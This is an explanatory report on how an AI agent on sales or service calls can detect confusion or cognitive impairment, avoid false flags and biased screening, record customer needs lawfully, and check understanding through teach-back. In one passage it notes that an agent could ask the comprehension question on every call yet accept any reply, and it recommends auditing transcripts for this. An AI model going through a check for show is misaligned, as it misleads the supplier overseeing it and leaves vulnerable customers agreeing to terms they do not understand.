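Researchers also hoped to detect confusion from pauses, tone of voice and facial expressions. Early work looked mainly at faces. In *Detecting Interlocutor Confusion in Situated Human-Avatar Dialogue* (Li, Kelleher and Ross, 2022), an on-screen character controlled by a researcher gave volunteers puzzles. Some were meant to confuse, such as one that gave the number of people in a playground and the number of girls, then asked how many teachers there were, which nobody could work out. In the 19 usable recordings, people given confusing puzzles showed more negative emotion, moved their eyes over a wider range and moved their heads less.

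*Transferring Studies Across Embodiments* (Li and Ross, 2022) repeated the study with a physical robot and 29 people, and again found the difference in gaze but not the difference in head movement. In both studies, people rated themselves as more confused only on the confusing maths problems, not on the logic or word problems. The researchers conclude from the first study that people aren't always aware of being confused. Some of the puzzles may also not have confused them.

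Confusion may not have a distinctive facial expression. Kim, Garlapati and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Confusion and Affective States Under Communication Failures*, recorded 35 people using a voice assistant that sometimes failed. Highly confused people variously reported feeling frustrated, irritated, unsure or focused, and their facial expressions differed accordingly. The researchers had trouble telling confusion from these other states without sound or context.

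The most discouraging result comes from *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025). A robot explained recipes to 40 people and made deliberate errors, such as interrupting, leaving things out or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. The best computer model tried to predict their answers from silent video of their faces and scored 0.48, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same method scored 0.78 on short clips of exaggerated confusion, so it could recognise an obviously confused face. Seventeen human raters, also working without sound, judged 56% of a sample of exchanges correctly and showed no agreement with one another. Evidently people often notice mistakes without showing it. However, the 40 participants had nothing at stake and could report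 mistakes with a button, so they may have felt less need to react visibly.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. In *Automatically Detecting Confusion and Conflict During Collaborative Learning* (2024), the best model was right 74% of the time. But only 4.7% of the data showed confusion and 9.3% showed conflict, so a program that never reported either would have been right about 86% of the time. The best F1 score for confusion was 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

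Estimating someone's proficiency in a language is a separate problem. Software already grades speech and essays in language exams, but candidates answer set questions and know they are taking a test. An agent has only a few unplanned sentences to judge from. How well someone speaks is also a poor guide to how much they understand, since many people can follow far more than they can say, and others have a polished greeting and little else. Asking which language the person would prefer is quicker and more reliable.

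### Detecting cognitive impairment from speech

The figures for cognitive impairment are better. They come from CognoMemory, a British screening tool in which a virtual agent asks 14 set questions, such as what has been in the news lately. Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, trained language models on transcripts from 720 people. They tested the models on another 150 people whose status clinicians had confirmed: 23 with dementia, 50 with mild cognitive impairment and 77 healthy. The F1 score was 0.83 for telling impaired people from healthy ones and 0.68 for telling all three groups apart. The two-way score was similar on three outside datasets, at 0.85 to 0.86.

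An agent making sales calls can't expect to do as well. The questions test memory, while a call about tariffs doesn't require the customer to recall the news. Nearly half the people in the test were impaired, a far higher share than among ordinary customers. The researchers also left out multilingual speakers, because their earlier work had shown that current systems were unreliable for that group. Even a perfect detector of impairment would not show whether someone had understood the exit fee.

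### Who gets flagged by mistake

That earlier work, *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026), drew on recordings of 1,395 people and tested its models on 421 healthy ones, so every label of impairment was a false alarm. The models mislabelled 13.2% of those who spoke only English and 33.2% of those who also spoke Somali, Chinese or a South Asian language. They classed a quarter of the South Asian group recruited in Sheffield as having dementia.

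The evidence points more to wording than to accent as the source of the bias. A model that used only the sound of the voice showed no significant difference between the groups, although it was the least accurate overall. Models that read the transcripts did show a difference, particularly for memory, word-fluency and reading tasks. When the researchers trained the models on an older American collection, the sound-based one was biased too. The researchers found no multilingual people with cognitive impairment who had enough English to complete the tasks, so the study can't show how many real cases the models would miss in that group.

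Speech recognition also introduces errors. On these recordings, two of the three recognisers that Pahar and colleagues tried made about 40 errors per 100 words. The rate did not differ significantly between monolingual and multilingual speakers, so it doesn't explain the gap in false alarms. But at that rate, the transcript can make anybody's answer look irrelevant. Many of the recordings were noisy and current recognisers probably make fewer errors, but customers' kitchens are noisy too. When an answer makes no sense, the agent should first suspect that it misheard.

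Dialect can also mislead. A Yorkshireman who says he is in "nine while five" means nine until five, but an agent that doesn't know the usage might hear a muddled answer. A stammer, a hearing aid or slurred speech after a stroke can produce long pauses and odd replies from someone who understands everything. Fitch and colleagues warn staff not to assume that a customer doesn't understand when the difficulty may be with hearing or communication. In text chat, a slow answer full of mistakes may come from dyslexia, a tremor, a small phone or a distraction such as cooking.

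Human judgement is not a safe standard for training an agent. When the lenders' staff named the usual causes of trouble with understanding, 44% said difficulty speaking English and 35% said being elderly, while only 3% said learning disabilities. Fitch and colleagues suspect that staff sometimes blame the most visible characteristic and miss the real cause. An agent trained on those employees' notes would learn to treat accents and old age as signs of poor understanding.

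A change in how a customer responds during the call is probably better evidence of confusion than any fixed trait. If she chats easily about the weather but answers only "yes" once the fees come up, her accent can't explain the change.

### What context adds

Context is whatever the agent knows apart from the customer's words and manner. It includes the time of day, whether she was expecting the call, how complicated the offer is, whether someone in the background is prompting her, and any note on her account. Context can make the same sign more or less worrying. For example, a long pause is more worrying before she gives her date of birth than before she chooses between four tariffs.

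The agent's own script can also cause confusion. In the lenders' survey, 7% of staff said the design of the application process was always or often the reason customers didn't understand. If one customer in five has trouble with the same sentence about exit fees, the supplier should rewrite it before it starts screening customers.

Context also affects how likely it is, before the customer says anything, that she won't understand. That initial likelihood has a surprisingly large effect on how far the agent can trust any later sign.

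### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agent calls 1,000 people, and 50 of them do not understand it. A screening program catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It therefore flags 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly, and misses 10. Although the program's rates sound quite good, only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct.

The share of flags that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

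where *b* is the base rate (the share of people who don't follow), *s* is the share of those people that the program catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags. The table keeps the same program and changes only the base rate.

| People in 1,000 who don't follow | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 14 | 98 | 12% | 3 |
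| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 90 | 72 | 91 | 44% | 18 |
| 190 | 152 | 81 | 65% | 38 |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 |

The first row matches the rate at which lenders' staff noticed serious trouble with understanding, four customers in 238. The row for 90 uses the share of American adults who have some cognitive impairment, and the row for 190 uses the share among those aged 65 and over, both from *CAtCh* (2025). The last row is close to the mix of people in the CognoMemory test. The rows show why a detector that does well in a laboratory can be wrong most of the time on the phone, though none of these rates measures how often people fail to follow a call.

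Some groups are also wrongly flagged more often than others. The CognoMemory models wrongly flagged 33% of healthy multilingual speakers. At that rate, if 50 of 1,000 callers didn't follow, the program would wrongly flag about 315 of the others, and only one flag in nine would be right.

A second check makes the flags more reliable. If the agent asks the 135 people it flagged a further question, and that check is as accurate as the first, about 42 flags remain and three-quarters of them are right, but the agent now misses 18 of the 50. These figures hold only if the two checks' errors are unrelated. An unfamiliar dialect that set off the first check may well set off the second, so the second should use a different kind of evidence, such as asking the person to explain the fee in their own words.

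### What to give everyone

Whether an agent should act on a flag that is right 30% of the time depends on how much harm the response does when the flag is wrong. There are 95 wrong flags for every 40 right ones, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person who needs it at least 2.4 times as much as it harms a person who doesn't.

Some responses easily pass that test. Repeating who is calling, using plain words, explaining one point at a time and offering the terms in writing take seconds and hurt nobody. An agent might as well do these things on every call, which also helps it reach the ten people the program missed. In health care this approach is called "universal precautions", a term from infection control, where staff handle every patient's blood as if it might be infectious. In health literacy, it means explaining things clearly to every patient, because any of them may have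 trouble understanding.

Other responses would fail the test if the agent relied on the flag alone. Refusing a sale, asking to speak to a relative or sending someone to a specialist team can humiliate a person who understood, or deny her something she wants. The agent needs stronger evidence before taking those steps, for example that the customer still can't say what she is buying after a second, simpler explanation.

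There is also a good case for targeting. An extra 30 seconds on each of 1,000 calls adds up to more than eight hours, nearly all of it spent on people who didn't need it, and a longer explanation can be harder for someone with a poor memory to follow. Interpreters and trained staff are too scarce to put on every call. General precautions do little for unusual needs, since plain English won't help someone who speaks only Polish.

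People also seem to value individual treatment. In 20 in-depth interviews by Critical Research, every good experience with a financial firm involved support that felt tailored to the customer, and the bad ones involved a standard approach. The sample is small, but it counts against treating everyone identically. A sensible agent would take the easy precautions with everyone and treat a weak sign as a reason to ask a question, since asking does little harm if the sign was wrong.

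### Recording a need or a diagnosis

A flag can do harm even if the agent never acts on it during the call, because the business may store it. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) describes as good practice both using AI to help identify possible vulnerability and keeping central records of customers' needs, so that people don't have to explain themselves repeatedly. In March 2026, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a joint statement that covers privacy in more detail. One of its examples is a firm that analysed customers' transactions and chat messages to give them a vulnerability "score", then adjusted its support accordingly.

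The regulators don't object to this, but they set out what the law requires. Health information counts as special category data, so a firm needs both an ordinary lawful basis for using it and a separate condition, such as explicit consent or substantial public interest. A firm that relies on public interest must also meet one of 23 further conditions, such as protecting the economic well-being of certain people at risk. It must collect no more data than it needs, take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and tell people how it uses it. If the processing is likely to be high risk, the firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment. If a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, further rules apply, including a right to ask for human intervention.

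An agent that guesses at dementia from a customer's voice would struggle to meet several of these requirements. In the example above, a program that noted each flag as "possible cognitive impairment" would record a false suspicion about at least 95 people, who couldn't correct it unless somebody told them about it. Explicit consent is an awkward basis too, because the person may not understand the request.

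Recording what the person needs is usually better than recording a suspected condition. From "Send terms in writing and explain one point at a time", the next agent knows what to do, and the customer can confirm or change it. "Possible dementia" is more intrusive and less useful, because the next agent can't tell from it what would help. A need can still hint at a health condition, so the privacy rules may also apply to it, but it reveals less and is easier to check. After the energy call, a good note might read: "Thought we were calling about her meter. Has not agreed to a tariff. Wants someone to ring her about the meter."

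## How can an agent find out whether someone has understood?

A comprehension check is anything an agent does to find out whether someone has understood. A weak sign of confusion is a reason to ask the person a question. The obvious one, "Do you understand?", is quick to ask, but the agent learns very little from the answer because people who are lost often say yes.

### Why people say yes

Most of the research on checking comes from medicine, because doctors and nurses face this problem every day. According to AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, some patients say they understand because they mistakenly think they do, and others because they are embarrassed to admit confusion. A kinder tone may help an embarrassed patient speak up, but it can't help someone who is sincerely mistaken, like the woman who thinks the call is about her meter.

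In *Does that make sense?*, the family doctor Coleman (2026) warns clinicians about several other sources of false reassurance. Nods and "mm-hmm" encourage the speaker to go on but show little about whether the listener has understood. Asking "Do you have any questions?" is no more reliable. Coleman quotes a patient whose mind goes blank when asked, who finds every possible question silly or embarrassing, and who smiles until the doctor leaves. "What questions do you have?" is probably better because it implies that there will be some, but it still works only for people who know what they have missed.

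Satisfaction surveys mislead too. In the American surveys that Coleman collected, between 92% and 97% of patients or their families said that staff always or usually explained things in a way that was easy to understand. Yet when Coleman and a colleague studied 50 hospital patients, 55% had trouble with at least one term on the whiteboard in their own room. The figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different people. Still, a supplier that ends each call by asking "Was our assistant easy to follow?" should expect a high score whether or not its customers know about the exit fee.

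Some people are especially likely to say yes. *When in Doubt, Say Yes* (Sigelman and colleagues, 1981) examined interviews with people with intellectual disabilities. The interviewers sometimes asked about the same thing in two opposite forms, and many people said yes to both, although both answers could not be true. In the energy call, this would be a customer who says yes to "Do you want to keep your present plan?" and yes again to "Do you want to change plans?" The same research group found that either-or questions produced less of this bias.

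Finlay and Lyons, who reviewed the research in 2002, argued that acquiescence is often caused by the question rather than by a submissive personality. People say yes when the wording is too complicated or when the question asks for a judgement they find difficult. An agent can reduce the first problem by asking shorter questions.

### Saying yes to keep the peace

People without any disability also say yes for social reasons. Liberman, who studied conversations between Aboriginal and white Australians, wrote in 1980 about "gratuitous concurrence", which means saying yes to a question whether or not one agrees with it or even understands it. The linguist Eades later brought the term into Australian legal practice. Speakers of Aboriginal English, the varieties of English that many Aboriginal Australians speak, may say yes to show willingness to cooperate or to keep an awkward encounter smooth.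 Gratuitous concurrence is more likely when someone in authority asks a long run of yes-or-no questions.

In 1995 a court in Brisbane heard charges against six police officers who had driven three Aboriginal boys, aged 12 to 14, out of the city at night and left them there. Under cross-examination the boys said yes to suggestions that they had gone willingly, and the magistrate dismissed the charges. Eades argued that the lawyers had exploited gratuitous concurrence and that the court had wrongly taken the boys' answers as literal agreement.

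A company's agent has less power than a barrister, but an agent following a sales script also asks a series of questions to which yes is the easy answer, then treats the last yes as agreement to a contract. When something important depends on the answer, an agent should avoid relying on a bare yes from anybody. It shouldn't discount what Aboriginal customers say, which would be insulting and inaccurate.

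People speaking a second language have another reason not to say when they haven't understood something, which is that the problem often resolves itself. The linguist Firth described this habit in 1996, using business calls between people who were all speaking English as a foreign language. In one call, a buyer tells a Danish exporter that some cheese is "blowing". The exporter doesn't know what this means but says "I see, yes". He asks what the word means only when the buyer wants to know what they should do about the blowing cheese.

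The exporter's "yes" was polite and sensible, but he hadn't understood. This became clear when he faced a question he couldn't answer without understanding. A good comprehension check deliberately asks that kind of question.

### Teach-back, step by step

The best-known check of this kind is teach-back, in which the person restates the information in their own words and the speaker corrects any mistakes and asks again. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a loop that continues until the patient can correctly recall the information. The correction is essential, because an agent that hears a wrong restatement and moves on has tested the customer's understanding without improving it.

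How a speaker introduces the question also matters. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends starting with a "framing statement" such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly." A wrong answer then reflects on the explanation rather than the listener. Without this statement, a request to restate can sound like an exam. In *Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019), a trainee doctor was recorded asking a patient, "Can you tell me again what I just told you?" After an hour's training, trainees were more likely to say they had covered a lot and then ask the patient to summarise the plan.

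For the exit fee in the energy call, teach-back could go like this:

1. The agent explains one point and stops. "If you leave this plan before the twelve months are up, you pay £150. If you stay for the twelve months, you don't pay that fee."
2. It takes responsibility for the explanation and asks an open question. "I'd like to check that I've explained that properly. How would you describe the fee to a friend?"
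3. It compares her answer with what she needs to know, which here is how much the fee is, when she would owe it and when she wouldn't.
4. If something is missing or wrong, it explains that part again in different words. Suppose she says, "It's a hundred and fifty pounds to join." The agent could answer, "I didn't make that clear. Joining is free. The £150 is only for leaving early."
5. It checks again with a different question. "Say you moved house in April and ended the plan then. What would you have to pay?"

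The agent should decide what counts as a good answer before it asks. Otherwise it may accept "Yes, the fee, that's fine", which mentions the fee but doesn't show that the person understands it. Feinberg and colleagues recorded two patients who answered a request to restate the plan with "I'm good" and "Everything is good." These are friendly refusals, and an agent that receives one still doesn't know whether the person has understood.

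The question about April can also lead the customer to connect the fee with her own life, which a request for a summary can't do. She might reply, "Oh, I'd owe the hundred and fifty. And I am moving, I'm going to my daughter's in the spring." The agent then learns about her plans without having to pry.

In this call, the woman thinks the agent is calling about her meter, so it would be pointless to check first whether she understands the exit fee. The agent would have to start with a more basic question, such as "Just so I know I've been clear, what would you say I'm calling about?", which would probably reveal the misunderstanding within seconds.

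One round of teach-back is not always enough. In one study that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, 42 people learned to use an inhaler. After one round, 86% used it correctly, and after a second, everyone did. The study had no comparison group, and using an inhaler is a physical skill that people can demonstrate. But the result suggests that a second round is usually worth trying when someone's first answer is wrong.

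### What police cautions add

Police officers have to caution suspects about their rights, including the right to silence, and a suspect who doesn't understand may give that right up. In 1976 a judge in Australia's Northern Territory set out guidelines, known as the Anunga rules, for questioning Aboriginal suspects. Under these rules, reading the caution and asking "Do you understand that?" isn't adequate. The officer should explain the caution in simple terms, then ask the suspect to say what it means, phrase by phrase.

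The Communication of Rights Group, an international group of linguists, psychologists and lawyers, gave similar advice in its 2015 guidelines for suspects who aren't native speakers of English. To establish understanding, officers should ask the suspect to restate each right in their own words rather than rely on yes-or-no questions. If the suspect has difficulty doing this in English, officers should stop until a professional interpreter is available. The group also recommends recording the whole exchange on video.

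In teach-back, a nurse who asks a patient to restate the dose wants the patient to take the right dose. An officer who asks a suspect for a restatement may well hope that the suspect will talk, and so has a reason to accept a poor one. The guidelines therefore require officers to get a restatement before going on and to record it on camera, so that someone else can judge it later.

A sales agent is more like the officer than the nurse, because the supplier gains if the customer signs. So it makes sense to use the officer's stricter procedure for the terms that could cost her money. The agent would not complete the sale until she had explained the fee in her own words. The supplier would keep her answer, because a ticked box marked "customer confirmed understanding" wouldn't let anyone check whether she had understood.

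Asking someone to restate a caution can also mislead. A suspect may explain the right to silence correctly and still believe that staying silent will look like guilt or make the officer angry. Similarly, a customer may describe the exit fee correctly but think she has to accept the plan to keep her electricity on. The agent needs to ask about this separately, with a question such as "What happens if you say no to this?"

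### How good is the evidence for teach-back?

Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back, nine of them randomised trials, and reported benefits in 19. But they rated seven of the studies as weak and only four as strong, and the studies measured very different outcomes, including knowledge, inhaler technique, hospital readmissions and happiness. In many, teach-back was only part of a much larger programme. In one, women with breast cancer attended eight to eleven sessions of up to two hours each. They were happier afterwards than women who hadn't attended, but that is little evidence of whether asking one question about an exit fee is useful.

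The closest study to the energy call is a randomised trial of 637 callers to an Australian telephone health service. Callers who received teach-back seemed more confident about what to do next and seemed to know more about the services available. Both results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), so they are encouraging but could be due to chance.

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied a brief, simple version of teach-back. They followed 483 adults leaving the emergency department of a Dutch hospital with a new diagnosis. The first 239 had the usual conversation with a doctor, and the next 244 also had a teach-back with a nurse afterwards. A researcher asked everyone about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and the symptoms that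 should bring them back to hospital, then asked again by phone two to four days later.

| Patients whose understanding was incomplete | Usual conversation | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one topic, at discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| On at least one topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| On when to return to hospital, at discharge | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| On when to return to hospital, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

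Patients had the most trouble knowing which symptoms should make them return, and teach-back helped most with this topic. Like an exit fee, this information matters only if something happens later, and people can easily nod at it and then forget it.

The improvement at discharge probably overstates the method's effect, because the nurses had just rehearsed with patients the same four topics the researcher asked about. The figures from two to four days later are a better guide, and by then the gap had shrunk by about half. Mahajan and colleagues also didn't assign patients at random, and the second group had extra time with a nurse, which might have helped even without teach-back. They also excluded many of the people an agent most needs to check: those who spoke too little Dutch, had dementia or delirium, or were intoxicated.

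Reviews published in 2026 reach more cautious conclusions. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues from the same year, which pooled randomised trials with adult patients and their caregivers. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect on knowledge. Participants reported more confidence in managing their health and followed some advice better, but the certainty of that evidence was low or very low.

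Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, mostly parents. The best results were for giving children the right dose of medicine, and the reviewers rated that evidence as moderately certain. But the parents in those trials typically also got picture-based instructions, a demonstration or a tool for measuring the dose, so the results can't be attributed to teach-back alone. One trial did test teach-back separately. In it, 85 parents and carers learned from a visual aid how much toothpaste to put on a small child's brush, and about half of them also did teach-back. Both groups came about equally close to the right amount, perhaps because the picture was already clear enough that teach-back had little left to correct.

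*Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Vick and colleagues. It mapped 18 studies and found that knowledge and self-care improved more consistently than other outcomes. But only five of the studies were randomised trials, and Rosa and colleagues didn't pool the results or estimate the size of the effects. Vick and colleagues' analysis was stricter and found less, and in such cases it is usually wise to believe the stricter analysis.

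These disappointing results matter less to an agent than they might seem to, because most of the trials tested whether teach-back helps people learn. An agent first needs to know whether this customer has understood, and a check can detect confusion well even if it doesn't raise average knowledge. In the Dutch comparison group, for example, half the patients had missed something, which a researcher discovered by asking them to explain. Researchers rarely report how often a person who gives a good restatement has still misunderstood, which is the figure an agent would find most useful.

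There is still a strong case for asking a customer to explain a £150 fee in their own words, a method called teach-back. Asking takes little time and can reveal a specific mistake, which the agent can correct straight away. The evidence doesn't show that a customer who explains the fee correctly will remember it next week.

### People who believe they already check

Clinicians who believe in teach-back don't necessarily use it. Feinberg and colleagues recorded 80 visits by patients to 16 trainee doctors near Atlanta. The researchers report that the trainees thought they used teach-back 60% of the time, but the recordings contained it in only two visits (2.5%). The 60% is rough because the trainees chose between "never", "some", "many" and "all" patients, but two visits in 80 is still far fewer than "many".

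After an hour of training, the trainees used teach-back in 41 of 78 visits (53%), but six of the 16 never used it. Over the whole study, 37% of male patients got a teach-back, compared with 21% of female patients. The researchers couldn't explain this difference by the patients' health literacy.

Good performance in training doesn't guarantee that someone will check understanding in real conversations either. *Improving Patient Health Literacy During Telehealth Visits Through Remote Teach-Back Methods Training* (2023) describes a course for trainee doctors who see patients by video. In a practice simulation, nine of 12 trainees asked the patient to explain things in their own words. In a survey after the course, none of the eight who answered said they did so in most of their real remote visits.

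An agent has an advantage here because it doesn't get tired or run late, and a supplier can program it to check on every call that the customer understands the exit fee. But instructions don't guarantee that an agent will check, just as training doesn't guarantee that a doctor will. The supplier should count the checks in the transcripts and look at what the agent did after a wrong answer, because an agent could ask the right question on every call and accept any reply.

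### When a language model is told to check

An agent's developer could instruct it to monitor the customer's understanding. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 277 fluent English speakers. Each person chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. The model had a short instruction to explain the topic and, for some people, also had instructions to find out what they didn't know and adapt its explanations.

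With the longer instructions, the model tested people's prior knowledge more often and asked more questions to check their understanding. People rated it 4.1 out of 5 for this responsiveness, compared with 3.7 for the model with the short instruction. But they didn't understand the topic any better. They answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% in the other group. On questions that required them to use what they had learned, they scored 69.5% against 67.0%, which isn't a significant difference.

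With the longer instructions, fewer people had middling scores, and more did either well or badly. Fichtel and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach helps some people, but it seems to leave others worse off. That would be a problem for an agent, since the people who do worse may be the ones the checks are meant to protect. We can't confirm this from the study, because the researchers measured factual understanding only after the chat.

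The model was also inconsistent in responding to confusion, the step that matters most. In the 14 conversations where people signalled that they hadn't understood, a standard measure of text difficulty then fell by about 15% for the sleep cycle and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto. The sample was small and the results varied a lot, but a customer who says she is lost shouldn't get a harder explanation.

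People who did more explaining themselves scored slightly higher. This fits the idea behind teach-back, but the cause may run the other way, since someone who understands the sleep cycle finds it easier to explain. The study also didn't test teach-back, because the instructions never required the model to get a restatement before moving on. They also barred it from making its monitoring explicit, whereas teach-back begins by telling the person what the question is for. The study used Llama 3.1, which is now an old model. The safest conclusion is that telling a model to monitor understanding, without giving it a definite procedure, can make it seem more attentive without making people understand more.

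### Questions that make people less careful

Questions can even make people less cautious. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat, a car or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. It then gave each person three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement shown on their screen. In one example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive.

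People who had answered questions were more satisfied than people who hadn't been asked any (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time reading its answers, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted more of the correct ones too, 76% compared with 61%, so the questions made them more accepting in general.

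The effect was strongest when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of those faulty recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault concerned something else. Someone who had said she would rather install the lock herself got one she could install, and seems to have been less likely to notice that it would arrive too late.

Those questions were about what people wanted and didn't test their understanding, so the result isn't direct evidence against teach-back. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the answers reflected the preferences people had just given, so the extra trust may come from the personalised answers rather than the questions.

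But the result is a reason to be careful with calls that mix the two kinds of question. Suppose an agent asks the woman whether she prefers a fixed price and whether she likes paper bills, then offers her a plan with both. She may feel that the agent has looked after her and pay less attention to the exit fee. A comprehension question might have the opposite effect, because it directs her attention back to the fee. Zheng and colleagues suggest a similar question, which would follow the recommendation and ask people to compare it with their requirements, but they didn't test this.

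### What checking costs

Clinicians' first objection to teach-back is the time it takes. Coleman's estimate that it takes about a minute, and no longer than usual care, is optimistic. In the Dutch study, one of the two he cites, teach-back added an average of one minute and 39 seconds to a conversation of just over three minutes. The longest took almost nine minutes. Over 1,000 calls, the average would add 27.5 hours.

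The Dutch nurses covered four topics, though, and a sales agent can check only the one or two terms that would cost the customer most. The agent's own time matters little, but the customer may be busy. It seems reasonable to take 20 seconds of her time to check that she understands a £150 fee, but not the supplier's opening hours.

Embarrassment is harder to measure. An engineer who speaks perfect English may not enjoy explaining an exit fee to a machine. The framing statement helps, and so does asking everyone, because the agent can then honestly say, "I check this with all our customers." Mahajan and colleagues had nurses do the teach-back because patients tend to find them more approachable than doctors and might be less ashamed of not knowing an answer. Some people may find it easier to admit ignorance to a machine, while others may find being tested by one insulting. If a customer objects,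 the agent can state the fee once more, offer to send it in writing, and move on.

A more basic problem is that someone can pass the check by repeating the terms without understanding them. Asking for "your own words" discourages this but doesn't prevent it. A made-up case works better, because the agent never said what happens to someone who moves in April, so the customer has to work it out. Changing the details on the second attempt helps for the same reason. If the person in the made-up case moves after 14 months instead, she pays no exit fee, and a customer who has only memorised "£150" will get it wrong.

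People can also understand the fee but fail a teach-back because they can't put it into words, perhaps because their English is weak or they have had a stroke. The agent can invite a Polish speaker to answer in Polish, if it handles Polish well enough. For someone who has trouble speaking, it can offer a choice: "If you left in April, would you pay £150 or nothing?"

A question with two options is easier to answer than an open question, but it is also easier to guess. Someone who has understood nothing will get one such question right half the time, and all three of three such questions right one time in eight. The agent should also vary the order of the options, since some people tend to pick whichever they heard last. By the third question, though, even a patient customer may start to feel that she is being tested.

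## What should an agent change once understanding is in doubt?

If a customer still can't say what the exit fee is for, asking her a third time won't help unless the agent changes something. It can change its wording, the language, the medium, the timing or the people involved. Some changes take seconds, while others could take up her afternoon or embarrass her in front of her family. The agent should start with the changes that burden her least and try the others only when it has good evidence that they're needed.

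### Eight steps, from cheapest to most intrusive

| Step | Passing confusion | Limited proficiency | Cognitive limitation | When to take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rephrase and shorten | Often enough | Helps a little | Helps | At any sign of doubt |
| 2. Give one point at a time | Helps | Helps | Helps a lot | At any sign of doubt |
| 3. Switch language or medium | Only if the line is bad | Often solves the problem | A different medium may help | She prefers it, or rephrasing has failed |
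| 4. Send it in writing | Seldom needed | She can translate it | She can go back over it | Money or a deadline is involved |
| 5. Allow time | A minute may do | Time to look up words | Minutes or days | She hesitates or loses the thread |
| 6. Invite a helper she chooses | Seldom needed | Someone who speaks both languages | Someone she trusts | She wants one, or two explanations have failed |
| 7. Hand over to a human | If the agent is what confuses her | Staff who speak her language | Trained staff | She asks, is distressed, or two explanations have failed |
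| 8. Postpone, or don't conclude | If it is a bad moment | Until she has language help | Until a better time, if there is one | She still can't say what she would be agreeing to |

An agent shouldn't make people work through the steps in order. If a customer says "Polish, please", it should switch to Polish at once, and it should transfer anyone who asks for a person. If a caller smells gas, the agent should give her one short instruction and the emergency number, because a delay could kill her.

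A weak sign of misunderstanding is enough for the first five steps. Unless the customer asks for steps 6 to 8, a reasonable rule is to save them until the agent has explained the point in two different ways and she has given a wrong answer after each. The answers have to be wrong about something that matters, such as when she would owe the £150.

Li and Ross (2022) sketched a similar sequence for robots in *Dialogue Policies for Confusion Mitigation in Situated HRI*. It has seven moves: repeat the information, ask for a response, add detail, rephrase, give the right answer, admit that the information was at fault, and change to an easier question or another topic. If one move doesn't clear up the confusion, the robot tries the next. They proposed a separate policy for people who are frustrated and ready to give up, because someone still working on the problem may only need a moment.

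The sketch was untested when Li and Ross published it, and its order looks wrong for a sales call. Rewording should usually come before repetition, and the agent should admit early that its explanation was unclear.

### How much does simpler wording help?

The largest trial of simplified text suggests that it helps, but usually not by much. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini model rewrite 31 difficult passages on subjects including medicine, law and finance. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the original, the simplified version or both, then asked two multiple-choice questions about each passage. Only some people could look back at the text.

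Among people who could look back at the text, those given the original versions answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and those given the simplified versions answered 48.2%, or about one more correct answer per 26 questions. The gain was much larger for medical research papers (14.6 percentage points) than for finance (5.5) or legal documents such as housing contracts (3.5), which are closer to an energy tariff. People who couldn't look back scored lower overall but gained about as much from simplification.

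These texts were deliberately hard, and the readers had no personal reason to care about them. A customer deciding on her own energy bill may gain more from simpler text. But people who read the simplified text still got more than half the answers wrong, so an agent that has simplified its explanation still needs to check whether the person understood.

A customer's confidence doesn't prove that they understand. Simplification made people feel more confident and find the task easier, even in subjects where their scores barely rose, and Guidroz and colleagues warn against treating confidence as a measure of comprehension. Their trial excluded people for whom English was neither a native nor a primary language, so it can't show how much simpler English helps someone with limited proficiency. It also didn't study people with dementia.

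Simplifying a text can make it longer. In all three examples that Guidroz and colleagues print, the new version is longer than the original because it explains technical terms. The added length suits a reader, but a listener has to hold the extra words in memory. On the phone, the agent should explain only the terms the listener needs and leave out the others.

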